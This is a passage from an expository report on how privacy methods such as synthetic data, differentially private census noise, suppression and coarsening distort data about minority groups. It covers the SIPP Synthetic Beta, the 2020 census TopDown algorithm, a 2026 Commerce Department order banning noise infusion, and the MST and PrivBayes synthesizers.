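More data would not help, because a survey of ten million people would also give 4.7. More copies would not help either, because each would show a minority return close to 4.7. With so little variance between copies, the combined confidence interval would be narrow and wrong. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, make the same point about combining rules in general, which can account for the uncertainty that synthesis adds but can't correct for relationships that the model leaves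 out.

Adding the interaction removes the bias, but the synthesizer must then estimate the minority's return from the minority's records alone. With very few records, this estimate may be worse than the shared one. In the example, sharing gives a smaller typical error only if the standard error of the separate estimate is above roughly 2.7 units, which is larger than the return. An agency is more likely to omit an interaction because nobody thought of it than because sharing would reduce the error, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of variables.

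### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The SIPP Synthetic Beta provides the best evidence on how a real product handles such relationships. It links a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, with tax and benefit records, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* explains. The Bureau released its seventh version in 2018, before the 2026 ban on noise infusion, which covers synthetic data as well as swapping.

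The file describes about 783,000 people, and all of its values are synthetic. The Bureau synthesized one variable at a time, mostly with regression models. It fitted each model to the real data, then used the model to draw new values based on the variables already synthesized. It made four copies this way for users to combine. The file does not satisfy differential privacy, so its errors come from modelling and random draws, not from privacy noise.

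In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (2024), Stanley and Totty, who both work at the Bureau, compared more than 500 statistics between the synthetic and confidential files. The median error was 8 percent for simple descriptions such as average earnings and 24 percent for results from statistical models. The second figure falls to 12 percent without one analysis of disability insurance.

Of 94 regression estimates, 59 led to the same conclusion in both files. In 31 cases, a relationship that was statistically significant in the confidential file disappeared from the synthetic one, and the other four showed a false or reversed relationship. The synthetic confidence intervals were almost twice as wide on average as the confidential ones, but only 35 percent of them contained the confidential estimate. Random draws alone would not produce so many misses, so bias in the models that generated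 the synthetic data must account for much of the error.

The results by race and origin are mixed. Median earnings were nearly identical in the two files for every demographic group that Stanley and Totty examined. The gap in hourly wages between Black and White workers had a similar size in both files, although the synthetic file showed its growth over time less clearly. Some other results differed more:

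| Result, after adjusting for other characteristics | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White earnings gap, survey data | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Non-White earnings gap, tax records | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Extra chance of missing tax earnings, Black people | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Extra chance of missing tax earnings, Hispanic people | 2.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Extra chance of missing tax earnings, people born abroad | 6.0 points | 7.6 points |

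The synthetic file overstates the earnings gap by about three percentage points, but understates the gap between men and women. Its error about Hispanic people could affect a downstream model less obviously, because developers often drop incomplete records before training and would probably drop too many Hispanic people's records from the synthetic file.

One of the relationships that disappeared, between birth date and schooling, resembles the omitted interaction. Economists sometimes use birth dates to estimate the return to schooling, because Americans born early in the year start school older and could historically leave after less schooling. In the confidential file, men born in the second quarter of the year had 0.07 more years of schooling than men born in the first. In the synthetic file the difference was less than 0.01, because the Bureau's model for education did not include date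 of birth. The estimated return to a year of schooling was about 22 percent in the confidential file and about 12 percent in the synthetic file, where the margin of error was too wide for the estimate to be useful.

This test shows that a real synthesizer lost a relationship its designers left out, but it covered only non-Hispanic White men, so it does not show that the loss harmed a minority. Comparing returns to education between racial groups would have tested directly for the error in the worked example, but Stanley and Totty did not make that comparison.

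A synthesizer can also preserve a subtle relationship. In the confidential file, White men whose birth dates made them eligible for the Vietnam War draft later earned about 11 percent less than others. The synthetic file reproduced this gap almost exactly.

Stanley and Totty regard their figures as a lower bound on what future products can achieve, since the Bureau designed the synthesizer in 2003 and newer methods based on decision trees are more accurate. This is reasonable for average accuracy. A decision tree can also discover an interaction that nobody specified, but it needs enough minority records to detect one that involves a minority group. The Bureau never meant researchers to rely on the synthetic file alone, and they could ask its staff to rerun their final analysis on the confidential data.

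### Businesses and small areas

The Census Bureau's Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database contains artificial histories of business establishments. Its designers modelled how each establishment's figures changed from year to year, whereas the SIPP Synthetic Beta was built mostly by modelling the level of people's earnings in each year. Stanley and Totty suspect that modelling levels explains some of the SIPP file's worst results, which involved changes in a person's earnings over time. In one such analysis, the return to schooling was 7.7 percent in the confidential file but 4.2 percent in the synthetic one. The business database's designers also compared some of its results with the confidential data, but the database does not record the race of business owners, so those comparisons can't show how synthesis affects data on racial minorities.

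The statisticians Joseph Sakshaug and Trivellore Raghunathan developed synthetic data for small areas, such as counties, where an agency may have interviewed only a few dozen people. Their hierarchical models estimate relationships in each county but pull the estimates towards what is typical of similar counties, more strongly when the survey includes fewer people from that county.

Suppose 30 percent of a county's respondents have diabetes, the model predicts 10 percent, and counties typically differ from the model's prediction by 5 percentage points. With 4,000 respondents, a simple model of this kind estimates 29.6 percent. With 40 respondents, it estimates 16.5 percent, because it treats most of the difference as chance. This improves average accuracy across many counties, but it makes a small county that really is unusual look much more typical than it is.

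A synthesizer that treats ethnic groups in the same way would pull the smallest groups most strongly towards the average. It would do less damage than the equation with a single return to education, because a group with more records could keep more of its own pattern.

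## Noise added to counts in the 2020 US census

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown algorithm, which adds differentially private noise to counts and then creates an artificial record for every resident to match the noisy counts. The Bureau makes its tables from these synthetic records. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts. The noise averages zero for every group, so the systematic errors come from the step that converts noisy counts into records.

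### From noisy counts to synthetic people

The redistricting data describe each person by voting age, Hispanic origin, race (63 combinations of six categories) and type of housing (eight types, such as household, prison or student residence). That makes 2 × 2 × 63 × 8 = 2,016 kinds of people. The algorithm must produce a count of each kind for each of 5.9 million census blocks, or 11.9 billion counts. The country had 331 million residents, so at least 97 percent of the true counts are zero.

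The algorithm first adds noise to counts at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (neighbourhoods of roughly 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. The counts include the total population and the number of people in each racial category, in several combinations of attributes, and in each of the 2,016 kinds of person. The noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Because every count gets its own noise, the block counts in a tract no longer add up to the tract's count, and many counts that should be zero are negative.

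Post-processing then works from the top down. The algorithm first finds the non-negative numbers closest overall to the nation's noisy counts, giving more weight to the less noisy counts, and rounds those numbers to whole numbers. It treats them as final and divides them among the states, staying as close as it can to the states' own noisy counts. It then divides each state's numbers among its counties, and so on down to the blocks. At each level from states to block groups, it sets each area's total population before filling in race and age. The Bureau added no noise to a few counts: each state's total population, and each block's number of housing units and of occupied group quarters of each type.

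Adding noise only to block counts would be simpler, but the errors would build up when blocks were summed into larger areas. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, using the whole budget on block totals gives each one a variance of 1. The national total would then be the sum of 5.9 million noisy counts, with a typical error of 2,400 people. Splitting the same budget equally among six levels raises the typical error for a block to about 2.4 people, but the national total then has the same typical error.

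### How the Bureau divided the budget

The Bureau measured privacy loss in ρ, a relative of ε that suits Gaussian noise better. The final budget for the redistricting data was ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for data about people and 0.07 for data about housing. In terms of ε, this is about 17 for people and 2.5 for housing, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel's review. The noise in a count about people has variance

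σ² = 1 / (ρ · c · d)

where ρ is 2.56, c is the geographic level's share of the budget, and d is the share of that level's budget that goes to the marginal containing the count. Tracts received 16.8 percent of the budget, and 38.2 percent of that went to total population. The noise in a tract's total therefore has a variance of 6.1, or a standard deviation of 2.5 people. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

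| Level | Share of the budget for people | Noise in total population (standard deviation) | Noise in each of the 2,016 detailed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none | 4.4 |
| State | 35.1% | none | 4.5 |
| County | 10.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Block | 4.0% | 89 | 3.2 |

The detailed counts for a tract contain about as much noise as those for the whole nation, which has roughly 80,000 times as many people. The noisy total for a block is useless on its own, since half of all inhabited blocks had 23 residents or fewer in 2010. The algorithm has to estimate the block's population from other noisy counts and from the much more accurate total for the block group.

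The states' large share of the privacy budget mostly serves American Indians and Alaska Natives. State totals need no noise, but 37 states contain American Indian or Alaska Native areas, and the Bureau measured the population of these areas separately from the rest of each state. This measurement took almost a third of the privacy budget for data on people. Without it, the counts for tribal lands would have been poor, because the algorithm is most accurate for areas that fit neatly into its hierarchy, and almost 40 percent of reservations cross county lines.

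Some groups' counts get more noise because of how the Bureau classifies people. In its table of race by Hispanic origin, non-Hispanic people who report only White as their race form a single count, while the Hispanic population is the sum of 63 counts, one for each combination of races. In a tract, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 2.2, so the noise in the Hispanic total has a standard deviation of about 18. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in the Bureau's noisy counts, which were least accurate for Hispanic and multiracial people. Post-processing removes most of the difference. When Abowd and colleagues ran the final version of the Bureau's system on 2010 data, the average error in a tract's Hispanic count was about four people.

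The Bureau set its privacy budget partly by raising it until the data met an accuracy target. In areas of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of its true value 95 percent of the time. The final version met this target even for towns of 200 to 249 people. But the target does not cover smaller groups. In a town with 300 White, 180 Black and 20 Asian residents, the data could count all 20 Asian residents as White and still meet the target, because the White share would rise only from 60 to 64 percent.

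The final budget also gives a very loose privacy guarantee. At ε = 19.6, the sum of the two parts, it allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 330 million. The National Academies panel doubted that such a budget provides much actual protection. The noise still weakened the reconstruction attack described earlier, so the formal bound understates the protection in at least that case.

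### Why removing negative counts moves people

Suppose 200 members of a minority group live in an area of 100 blocks. Ten blocks have 20 members each, and the other 90 have none. An agency adds Laplace noise with scale 2 (ε = 0.5) to the group's count in every block. The counts for the empty blocks still average zero, because about half come out positive and half negative. The agency then replaces the negative counts with zero, and the average for an empty block becomes

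∫₀^∞ x · ¼e^(−x/2) dx = 1

The 90 empty blocks therefore gain about 90 people. Noise almost never pushes a count of 20 below zero, so the other ten blocks keep their average of 20, and the group appears to have 290 members. If the agency knows the true total is 200, it can multiply every count by 200/290. The average count in the ten blocks where members live then falls to about 14, and 62 members appear in blocks where none of them live. A majority group with 100 people in every block would lose nobody, because it has almost no negative counts to remove.

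The TopDown algorithm uses constrained optimization instead of scaling. In this example, it would find the non-negative numbers that add up to 200 and have the smallest total squared distance from the noisy counts. This is equivalent to subtracting about 2.5 from every block's noisy count and setting negative results to zero. The blocks where the group really lives then average 17.5 members, and about 25 members appear elsewhere. Optimization reduces the misplaced share of the group from 31 to 13 percent but does not eliminate the bias.

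The real algorithm's errors followed this pattern in the test on 2010 data. The 191,000 blocks that had housing but no residents gained 2.7 people on average, so the algorithm placed about 525,000 people where nobody lived. Blocks with more than 1,000 residents typically lost 26.

Racially diverse areas also tended to lose people. Abowd and colleagues divided block groups into fifths by diversity. Block groups in the most diverse fifth lost an average of 2.9 people, while those in the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. A likely reason is that homogeneous areas have more counts of zero, which can only go up, so they gain people at the expense of areas with fewer zeros. A typical block group has about 1,240 residents, so these shifts are about 0.2 percent of its population.

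The Bureau's main remedy was to estimate total population first. This cut the average loss in the most diverse tracts from 0.26 people to 0.04, but made no difference to blocks, where the algorithm estimates everything in one step. The National Academies panel cites the same problem in a British trial of a top-down method on mortality data, where adding noise to zeros and small counts caused significant bias.

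### Tests with early settings

Between October 2019 and August 2021, the Bureau released demonstration files made by running successive versions of the algorithm on 2010 data. The October 2019 file had an ε of 6, the two files of April 2021 had 12.2 and 4.5, and the last had 19.6. Several widely cited studies used early files, so they describe more noise than the published 2020 data contain.

Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020), in *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States*, used an early version of the census noise method with an ε of 6. They calculated mortality rates from the noisy population counts and compared them with rates based on the published 2010 counts. The rates changed more for Black and Hispanic people than for non-Hispanic White people, and changed most in rural and thinly populated areas.

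In the Bureau's test at the final settings, a county's Hispanic count was off by about ten people on average. In a county with 200 Hispanic residents and two deaths a year among them, an error of ten would change the death rate by about 5 percent. Chance would change it far more, because a yearly death count that averages two typically varies by 1.4, or 70 percent.

Two civil rights organizations, MALDEF and Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC, also examined an early version and warned in April 2021 that its errors could harm Latino and Asian American communities in redistricting. Two months later, the Bureau raised the privacy-loss budget and changed the post-processing.

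*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the April 2021 files with the published 2010 populations of precincts in eight states. Precincts are voting areas from which states often build districts. Because swapping leaves total populations unchanged, the published figures were a sound baseline. At ε = 12.2, the average precinct was off by 18 people, or 1 percent. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people, while homogeneous ones gained them. The statistical model behind this finding explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation in errors, so a precinct's racial mix is a weak predictor of its error. But small losses add up when mixed precincts lie next to each other. Two congressional districts in and around Philadelphia changed by about 2,150 people on average, compared with 308 for all the districts in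 the study.

Kenny and colleagues repeated their analysis on the Bureau's final demonstration file and found that the bias against mixed precincts had fallen by about half. It no longer built up in large districts, where the largest error fell from 2,164 people to 319. The Bureau had largely removed the bias from tracts and counties, but precincts do not fit into the algorithm's hierarchy. Moving people from mixed to homogeneous precincts makes segregation look greater, whereas the spillover into empty blocks in the worked example makes it look smaller. The net effect on measured segregation therefore depends on the place.

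The same study shows how such errors can affect predictions about individuals. Lawyers in voting rights cases often need to know voters' race, which most states do not record. A standard method estimates it from each voter's name and address, using Bayes' rule:

P(race | name, block) ∝ P(name | race) · P(race | block)

The last term comes from census data. In a block with 11 Black and 9 White residents, a voter whose name is equally common in both groups is more likely to be Black. If noise changes these counts to 9 Black and 11 White, the method will classify every such voter in the block as White.

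Using surnames and addresses, the method misclassified the race of 15.1 percent of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, both with the original data and with the ε = 12.2 file. In the East Ramapo school district in New York, however, it identified fewer voters as Black or Hispanic with the noisy file, especially in blocks where they were the majority. Kenny and colleagues simulated 10,000 maps of the district's electoral wards. With the original data, 6,774 had two wards in which most voters were Black or Hispanic. With the noisy file, 58 percent of those maps appeared to have fewer than two, and no map appeared to gain any.

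This result comes from one school district, and swapping had already altered the baseline racial data. With the final file, overall accuracy was again almost unchanged, but individual predictions still differed enough that they might affect a voting rights case.

### Evidence from the noisy measurements

Errors in racial counts are harder to measure than errors in total population, because the true counts are confidential and swapping distorted the published ones. In April 2023, the Bureau released the noisy measurements from a run on 2010 data, meaning the counts with noise added but before post-processing. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues used them to estimate the errors of both swapping and the noise-based method without seeing the true counts.

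Let t be an area's count after post-processing, and n its noisy measurement. Both equal the true count plus an error, so the true count cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The noise in n averages zero, which means that over many areas

average of (t − n) = average bias of t

The typical size of the errors follows from a similar formula:

mean squared error = average of [(t′ − n)² − σ²]

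Here σ² is the known variance of the noise, and t′ comes from a separate run of the algorithm, so its errors are independent of the noise in n. The estimates are imprecise because n is so noisy, and a few of the estimated mean squared errors are negative.

Post-processing produced most of the data's accuracy and also their bias. It reduced the average error in a block's total population from 39 people to 4.9. A block's count of a racial group was typically off by about three people, which is more than the whole group in many blocks. Swapping produced errors of similar size in racial counts. In the largest towns and cities, Kenny and colleagues found that swapping tended to overcount White people and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian people, while the TopDown algorithm had a smaller average bias.

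The bias against racially mixed areas was small. Counts for precincts and block groups that were 30 to 70 percent non-White fell by one to three people on average, and tracts showed no such pattern.

Averages like these can hide larger errors that recur in particular places. Kenny and colleagues compared the errors in total population from two independent runs and found a correlation of 0.45 for blocks, 0.62 for block groups and about zero for tracts. They square such correlations to estimate how much of the variation is systematic, which gives about 40 percent at most. That estimate is too low, because when two runs share a recurring error and are otherwise independent, the correlation itself is the systematic share. That share is therefore about 45 percent for blocks and 62 percent for block groups. Releasing several synthetic copies and averaging them, as Rubin proposed for surveys, would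 not remove this part of the error.

### Noise compared with the undercount

Census data contain errors before the Bureau adds any noise. To measure them, the Bureau interviewed a sample of households again in its 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey. It estimated that the census undercounted Hispanic people by 5.0 percent, Black people by 3.3 percent and American Indians on reservations by 5.6 percent, and overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.6 percent and Asian people by 2.6 percent.

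The census undercounted the Hispanic population by roughly three million people. In the Bureau's test on 2010 data, the TopDown algorithm changed the national Hispanic count by 14 people. The noise also matters little for counties, where it changed the total population by 1.75 people on average. In a simulation that Abowd and colleagues cite, missed and wrongly included people caused an average error of 964 per county.

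In census blocks, errors from the algorithm and from coverage are about equal, at 4.8 and 5.4 people. But coverage errors shrink much more than the algorithm's in smaller blocks. In blocks with one to nine residents, the average coverage error is 0.4 people, while the algorithm's is 3.3.

If the census misses 5 percent of a minority group and the algorithm's typical error in a block is three people, the two errors are about equal when the group has 60 members in that block. The noise is the larger error for smaller groups, while the undercount is larger for bigger groups and for almost any group across a whole city or county.

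In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and colleagues (2022) similarly compared how ordinary data error and privacy noise in child poverty estimates affect federal grants to school districts. In their simulations, data error misdirected roughly $1 billion, with marginalized groups losing most, and differentially private noise at ε = 0.1 misdirected about $50 million more. They tested a hypothetical noise mechanism, so the result does not measure the TopDown algorithm's effect. It does show that critics of privacy noise can overlook larger and equally uneven errors in the original data.

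### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies panel criticized the Bureau for adopting an untested method late in its planning, with no backup, and for continuing with it when serious problems emerged, but did not reject differential privacy in general. The algorithm processed people and housing separately, so some of the resulting data were impossible, such as blocks with residents but no occupied homes, or with occupied homes but no residents. The panel also questioned the usefulness of some of the data for small areas and small groups.

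A larger budget, ρ, would help such groups only slowly, because the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to 1/√ρ. Halving it requires four times the budget. When Abowd and colleagues raised ρ by 10 percent in a test, average errors fell by only about 3 percent. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues doubt that any increase would remove the bias against mixed precincts, because they attribute it to the Bureau's choice of which areas to make accurate.

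## Publishing less instead of adding noise

An agency can avoid random errors by publishing less. It can coarsen its figures, for example by grouping ages into ten-year bands, replacing towns with counties or rounding counts to the nearest ten. It can also withhold figures, which is called suppression. Both methods are older than differential privacy, and since June 2026 they have been the only ones the US Commerce Department allows its statistical agencies to use. Most of the information they remove concerns small groups and small places.

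### One table protected three ways

Suppose a town has three areas with 300 residents each, and a statistical agency wants to publish the number of White, Black and Asian residents in each area. The agency considers any count below five too revealing. The table lists the counts for the three groups in that order, except in the last column, which combines Black and Asian residents.

| Area | True counts | Suppressed | Rounded to tens | Groups merged |
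|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 240, 57, 3 | 240, –, – | 240, 60, 0 | 240, 60 |
| Centre | 150, 119, 31 | 150, 119, 31 | 150, 120, 30 | 150, 150 |
| South | 270, 28, 2 | 270, –, – | 270, 30, 0 | 270, 30 |
| Town | 660, 204, 36 | 660, 204, 36 | 660, 200, 40 | 660, 240 |

The agency first withholds the two counts below five, but anyone can subtract 240 and 57 from North's 300 residents and get 3. So it must withhold a second count in both North and South. If it wants these counts to cover as few people as possible, it will choose those for Black residents rather than White residents. To hide five Asian residents, it has now removed 85 Black residents from the published counts, 42 percent of the town's Black residents.

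A careful analyst can recover most of the missing information. The town totals imply that North and South have five Asian residents between them, so North must have between 55 and 60 Black residents. But someone who builds a dataset from the cells and skips the blanks will get 810 people, 81 percent of them White, although the town is 73 percent White. A synthesizer trained on that dataset would reproduce the error.

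Rounding keeps the Black counts nearly right but reduces the Asian counts in North and South to zero. Because it always turns counts below five into zero, these errors don't cancel when areas are added together. If a hundred areas had three Asian residents each, the rounded table would show none of the 300.

Merging the two groups removes Asian residents as a category. An analyst who splits the merged counts by the town's proportions will put nine Asian residents in North, where there are three, and about 22 in Centre, where there are 31. As with swapping, the group looks more evenly spread than it is. Merging also averages the groups' characteristics. If 20 percent of the town's Black residents and 5 percent of its Asian residents are poor, the merged rate is about 18 percent, more than three times the true rate for Asian residents. The agency could merge the areas instead and keep all three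 groups separate, but then the data would no longer show where in the merged area their members live.

### The Commerce Department's order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Order DAO 216-26) took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. It bans noise infusion, which it defines as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries", for every statistical product. Coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and reporting ranges, is now the preferred method. The agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

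The order does not override existing law, which requires the Census Bureau to keep personal information confidential. At the Joint Statistical Meetings in August, George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said that the Bureau still reads the law as forbidding any release that would let outsiders reidentify people, including by reconstructing records from tables (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*). If noise can't prevent such attacks, the Bureau has to remove detail instead.

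The order names no specific techniques. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. Swapping does not obviously fit the order's definition, because it moves real values and adds no random ones.

The order does not affect data that the Bureau has already published, and the Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Outside researchers who work in its secure data centres and employees who publish papers under their own names may use other methods. For now, agreements with twelve states still require noise in some employment data. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau may still release synthetic data for testing code, but not as the final product. Brookings' *What's the noise?* also lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta as exempt.

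The Bureau is also allowed to round counts at random. A count of 3 would become 10 with a probability of 30 percent and 0 otherwise, so it would still be 3 on average. This removes the bias of ordinary rounding, but the typical error is 4.6 people, about the same as from Laplace noise at ε = 0.3. A town planner reading the table would hardly notice whether the Bureau had used random rounding or the banned Laplace noise.

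### The case for the order

The order makes accuracy a primary objective, and its supporters argue that noise has damaged trust. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, says in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" undermined confidence in the department's products, but she did not respond to a request for examples. At the August conference, the Census Bureau's leaders said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to data users. They described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy question, with accuracy now the priority. Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, note that the leaders supported this with anecdotes, not research.

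The argument that publishing less protects trust better than adding noise has some merit. Readers can see that a blank cell or merged category leaves something out, but they can't tell a noisy count of 23 from a true one. A local official who finds one of the 2020 census blocks with residents but no occupied homes has good reason to doubt the other counts.

### The case against it

Critics mainly fear that coarsening and suppression will reduce detail, and the Census Bureau concedes that they can, especially for small areas and population groups. The Association of Public Data Users gives examples in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). Even county-level data may become hard to publish for the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Schools that plan by single year of age may get data only in five- or ten-year bands.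 Researchers could still apply to use the detailed records in a secure data centre, but many rural communities have no such centre nearby and no staff to send to one.

John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Census Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening "is guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He expects most political mapmakers to find the resulting redistricting data unusable. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Ted argues that coarsening and suppressing data as detailed as the census either makes it useless, especially for minorities, or leaves people exposed. Reconstruction attacks like the one on the 2010 census are much easier when every published figure is exact. A very small example is the subtraction that revealed North's three Asian residents.

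The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *This ACS Awareness Month, the ACS Needs Defending* compares the methods to ways of protecting children in a class photo. Noise pixelates their faces, coarsening pulls the camera back, and suppression crops some of them out. The comparison slightly understates the damage noise can do, because pixelation can also erase a face that is only a few pixels wide.

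APDU also disputes that the order will make published figures more accurate. For a single count, rounding to the nearest ten causes an average error of 2.5 people, while Laplace noise causes an average error of 1/ε, or one person at ε = 1, so noise is more accurate when ε is above 0.4. This comparison does not settle the dispute, because the two methods may not protect people equally well, and a real agency has to divide its privacy budget among many tables.

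Other objections concern how the department made the decision. It issued the order without public comment, which the law does not require for departmental orders, and without the expert review that usually precedes a change of this size. At least three speakers at the August conference said that favouring accuracy is a policy choice but restricting the methods is a technical decision for the agency's experts. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

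Much of the published criticism comes from a few people. Beth Jarosz, a vice president of APDU, co-wrote the account of the August conference and was one of NPR's main sources. Abowd helped design the method that the order bans. But APDU reports that some critics of the 2020 noise also oppose the order.

### The 2025 American Community Survey

The American Community Survey, an annual survey of households, was an early test. It is the only source of local estimates for most of its topics, which include income, language and health insurance. The Census Bureau usually publishes one-year estimates in September, but on 4 August 2026 it postponed the 2025 estimates. Its statement, quoted by The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, said it was looking for "DAO-compliant solutions". In September, Mark Mather of the research organization PRB said in an online discussion, *ACS Data Delay*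 (Jarosz, 2026), that some loss of detail seemed unavoidable and would probably be greatest for small places and small groups.

The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. The same day, CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of small-count tables with the releases for 2021 to 2024. It found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or a reduction in available data.

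This is good news for data users, but the one-year estimates were unlikely to show the largest losses. They cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables, as the Census Bureau (2026) confirmed before the release. All 33 of those Kansas counties are far too small. CTData also examined only a sample and did not test whether the new tables protect people as well as the old ones did. If the Bureau removed noise without withholding more data, the tables would look complete, but small groups would be easier to expose.

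The five-year estimates, which combine five years of responses to cover much smaller places, will be more informative. The Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working toward a release in January 2027. In that release, only the responses from 2025 fall under the new policy. The first five-year release without any noise infusion will be the one for 2029, so detail could disappear gradually, and a comparison with the previous year might not show the loss.

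People who train models may care more about the survey's microdata file of individual records. In mid-October, the release schedule still listed no date for the 2025 file (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families says noise infusion is often the only way to release such detailed records. If so, the order threatens these records more than it threatens tables for large cities.

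### Dropping the race questions

In August, Talking Points Memo's *A New Draft Rule for the Census Seeks Sweeping Changes* (2026) published a leaked draft rule that would stop the census from collecting data on race and ethnicity. The census has asked about race since 1790. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for 2030 cite DAO 216-26 as a reason to drop the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. They call this a pretext, which is a judgement about motives. APDU makes the same claim about the order's role, but bases it on news reports.

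The official proposal, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), followed in September and gives a different reason. According to its summary, the count that divides seats in Congress among the states should be "colorblind", and questions about immaterial characteristics such as race should not distort it. DAO 216-26 does not address what a census may ask.

A privacy argument for dropping the race questions would have some basis, because detailed racial counts are hard to protect without noise. But the department created much of that difficulty when it banned noise. If the census stopped asking about race, it would in effect suppress every racial group, and researchers could no longer use it to check whether synthetic data or a trained model misrepresents those groups.

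### Noise compared with missing figures

Events since June 2026 don't show whether noise harms minorities more than the alternatives do. The delay to the survey suggests that noise is hard to replace at short notice, and the October tables suggest that large areas can keep their detail, but neither offers much evidence about a group of twenty people in a small town.

The better method for such a group depends partly on how people use the figures. Take again a hundred areas with three Asian residents each. An analyst who adds up the noisy counts at ε = 1 would get 300, give or take about 14, if the agency has left negative counts alone. With ordinary rounding, the total would be zero. With suppression, the analyst would have an exact total of 300 if the agency published it, and no total otherwise. In any one area, a reader learns about as much from a blank that always means "one to four" as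 from the noisy count, but training software may discard the row or treat the blank as zero.

The Census Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the release will include a simulated version of the confidential file behind the tables, which may let outsiders compare protected figures directly with unprotected ones. This will work for racial groups only if the simulated file includes race and the proposed tables still report it in detail. The last redistricting data published without noise, from the 1980 census, had less detail on race than later files, no counts of people of voting age, and figures for individual blocks only in some areas.

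## Table synthesizers that keep some patterns and drop others

The TopDown algorithm could measure every combination of attributes because the redistricting data have only 2,016 of them per area. Most tables have far more. The 1940 census data used in NIST's 2018 competition for private synthesizers, for example, had 98 columns, which allowed about 5 × 10^205 different records. Modern private synthesizers therefore measure a few small marginals and fill in the rest by assumption, so a minority group's patterns may survive only if one of those marginals captures them.

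### From a few marginals to whole records

*Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes the winning synthesizer. It selects a few marginals (tables of counts, such as sex by employment), fills them in from the real records, and adds random noise to each count. It then looks for a distribution of complete records that fits all the noisy tables as closely as possible, and generates synthetic records from it. When many distributions fit equally well, it uses the most random one, which treats two attributes as related only if the measured tables link them.

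The paper gives an example with 1,000 people from the competition data. The synthesizer measures sex by labour force status and labour force status by school attendance, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each count. The sample includes 23 women in the labour force. The noise turns this count into −21, and the fitted distribution, which can't contain negative numbers, has no women in the labour force.

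In this example, the program also distorted the relationship between sex and school attendance, which no table covered. Noise raised the number of people outside the labour force who attended school from 59 to about 160 in the fitted distribution. With no table linking sex to school, the program labelled 72 percent of them as women, in line with women's share of everyone outside the labour force. In the real data, 51 percent were women. The number of women at school rose from 103 to 219, while the number of men rose only from 114 to 122.

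### MST, PrivBayes and AIM

MST, the general-purpose version of the winning entry, is named after the maximum spanning tree, which links all of a table's columns through pairs without forming a loop. MST scores each pair by how badly the synthetic data would misrepresent it if the two columns were treated as unrelated. It then picks high-scoring pairs, with some randomness to protect privacy, until every column is connected. This gives three of the six possible pairs for the hospital's four columns, or 11 of 66 for a table with twelve.

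MST must connect ethnic group to at least one other attribute, but it may connect it to only one. Suppose it links ethnic group to diabetes, and diabetes to return within thirty days. If 20 percent of patients with diabetes return, compared with 9 percent of other patients, and 30 percent of the synthetic minority patients have diabetes, then 12.3 percent of the synthetic minority patients will return. If the real rate for minority patients is 20 percent, most of the difference between them and other patients disappears. More data would not help, as with the omitted interaction in the income example.

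MST also merges rare values before it selects pairs. It combines an attribute's values if their noisy counts are less than three times the standard deviation of the noise, and later divides the merged records equally among them. With a standard deviation of 50, it would usually model ethnic groups of 90 and 10 people as one group and return about 50 members of each.

PrivBayes, which Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Privbayes*, uses a directed network. Each attribute depends on a few earlier ones, called its parents. For the hospital, the network might be

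P(group) · P(age | group) · P(diabetes | age, group) · P(return | age, diabetes)

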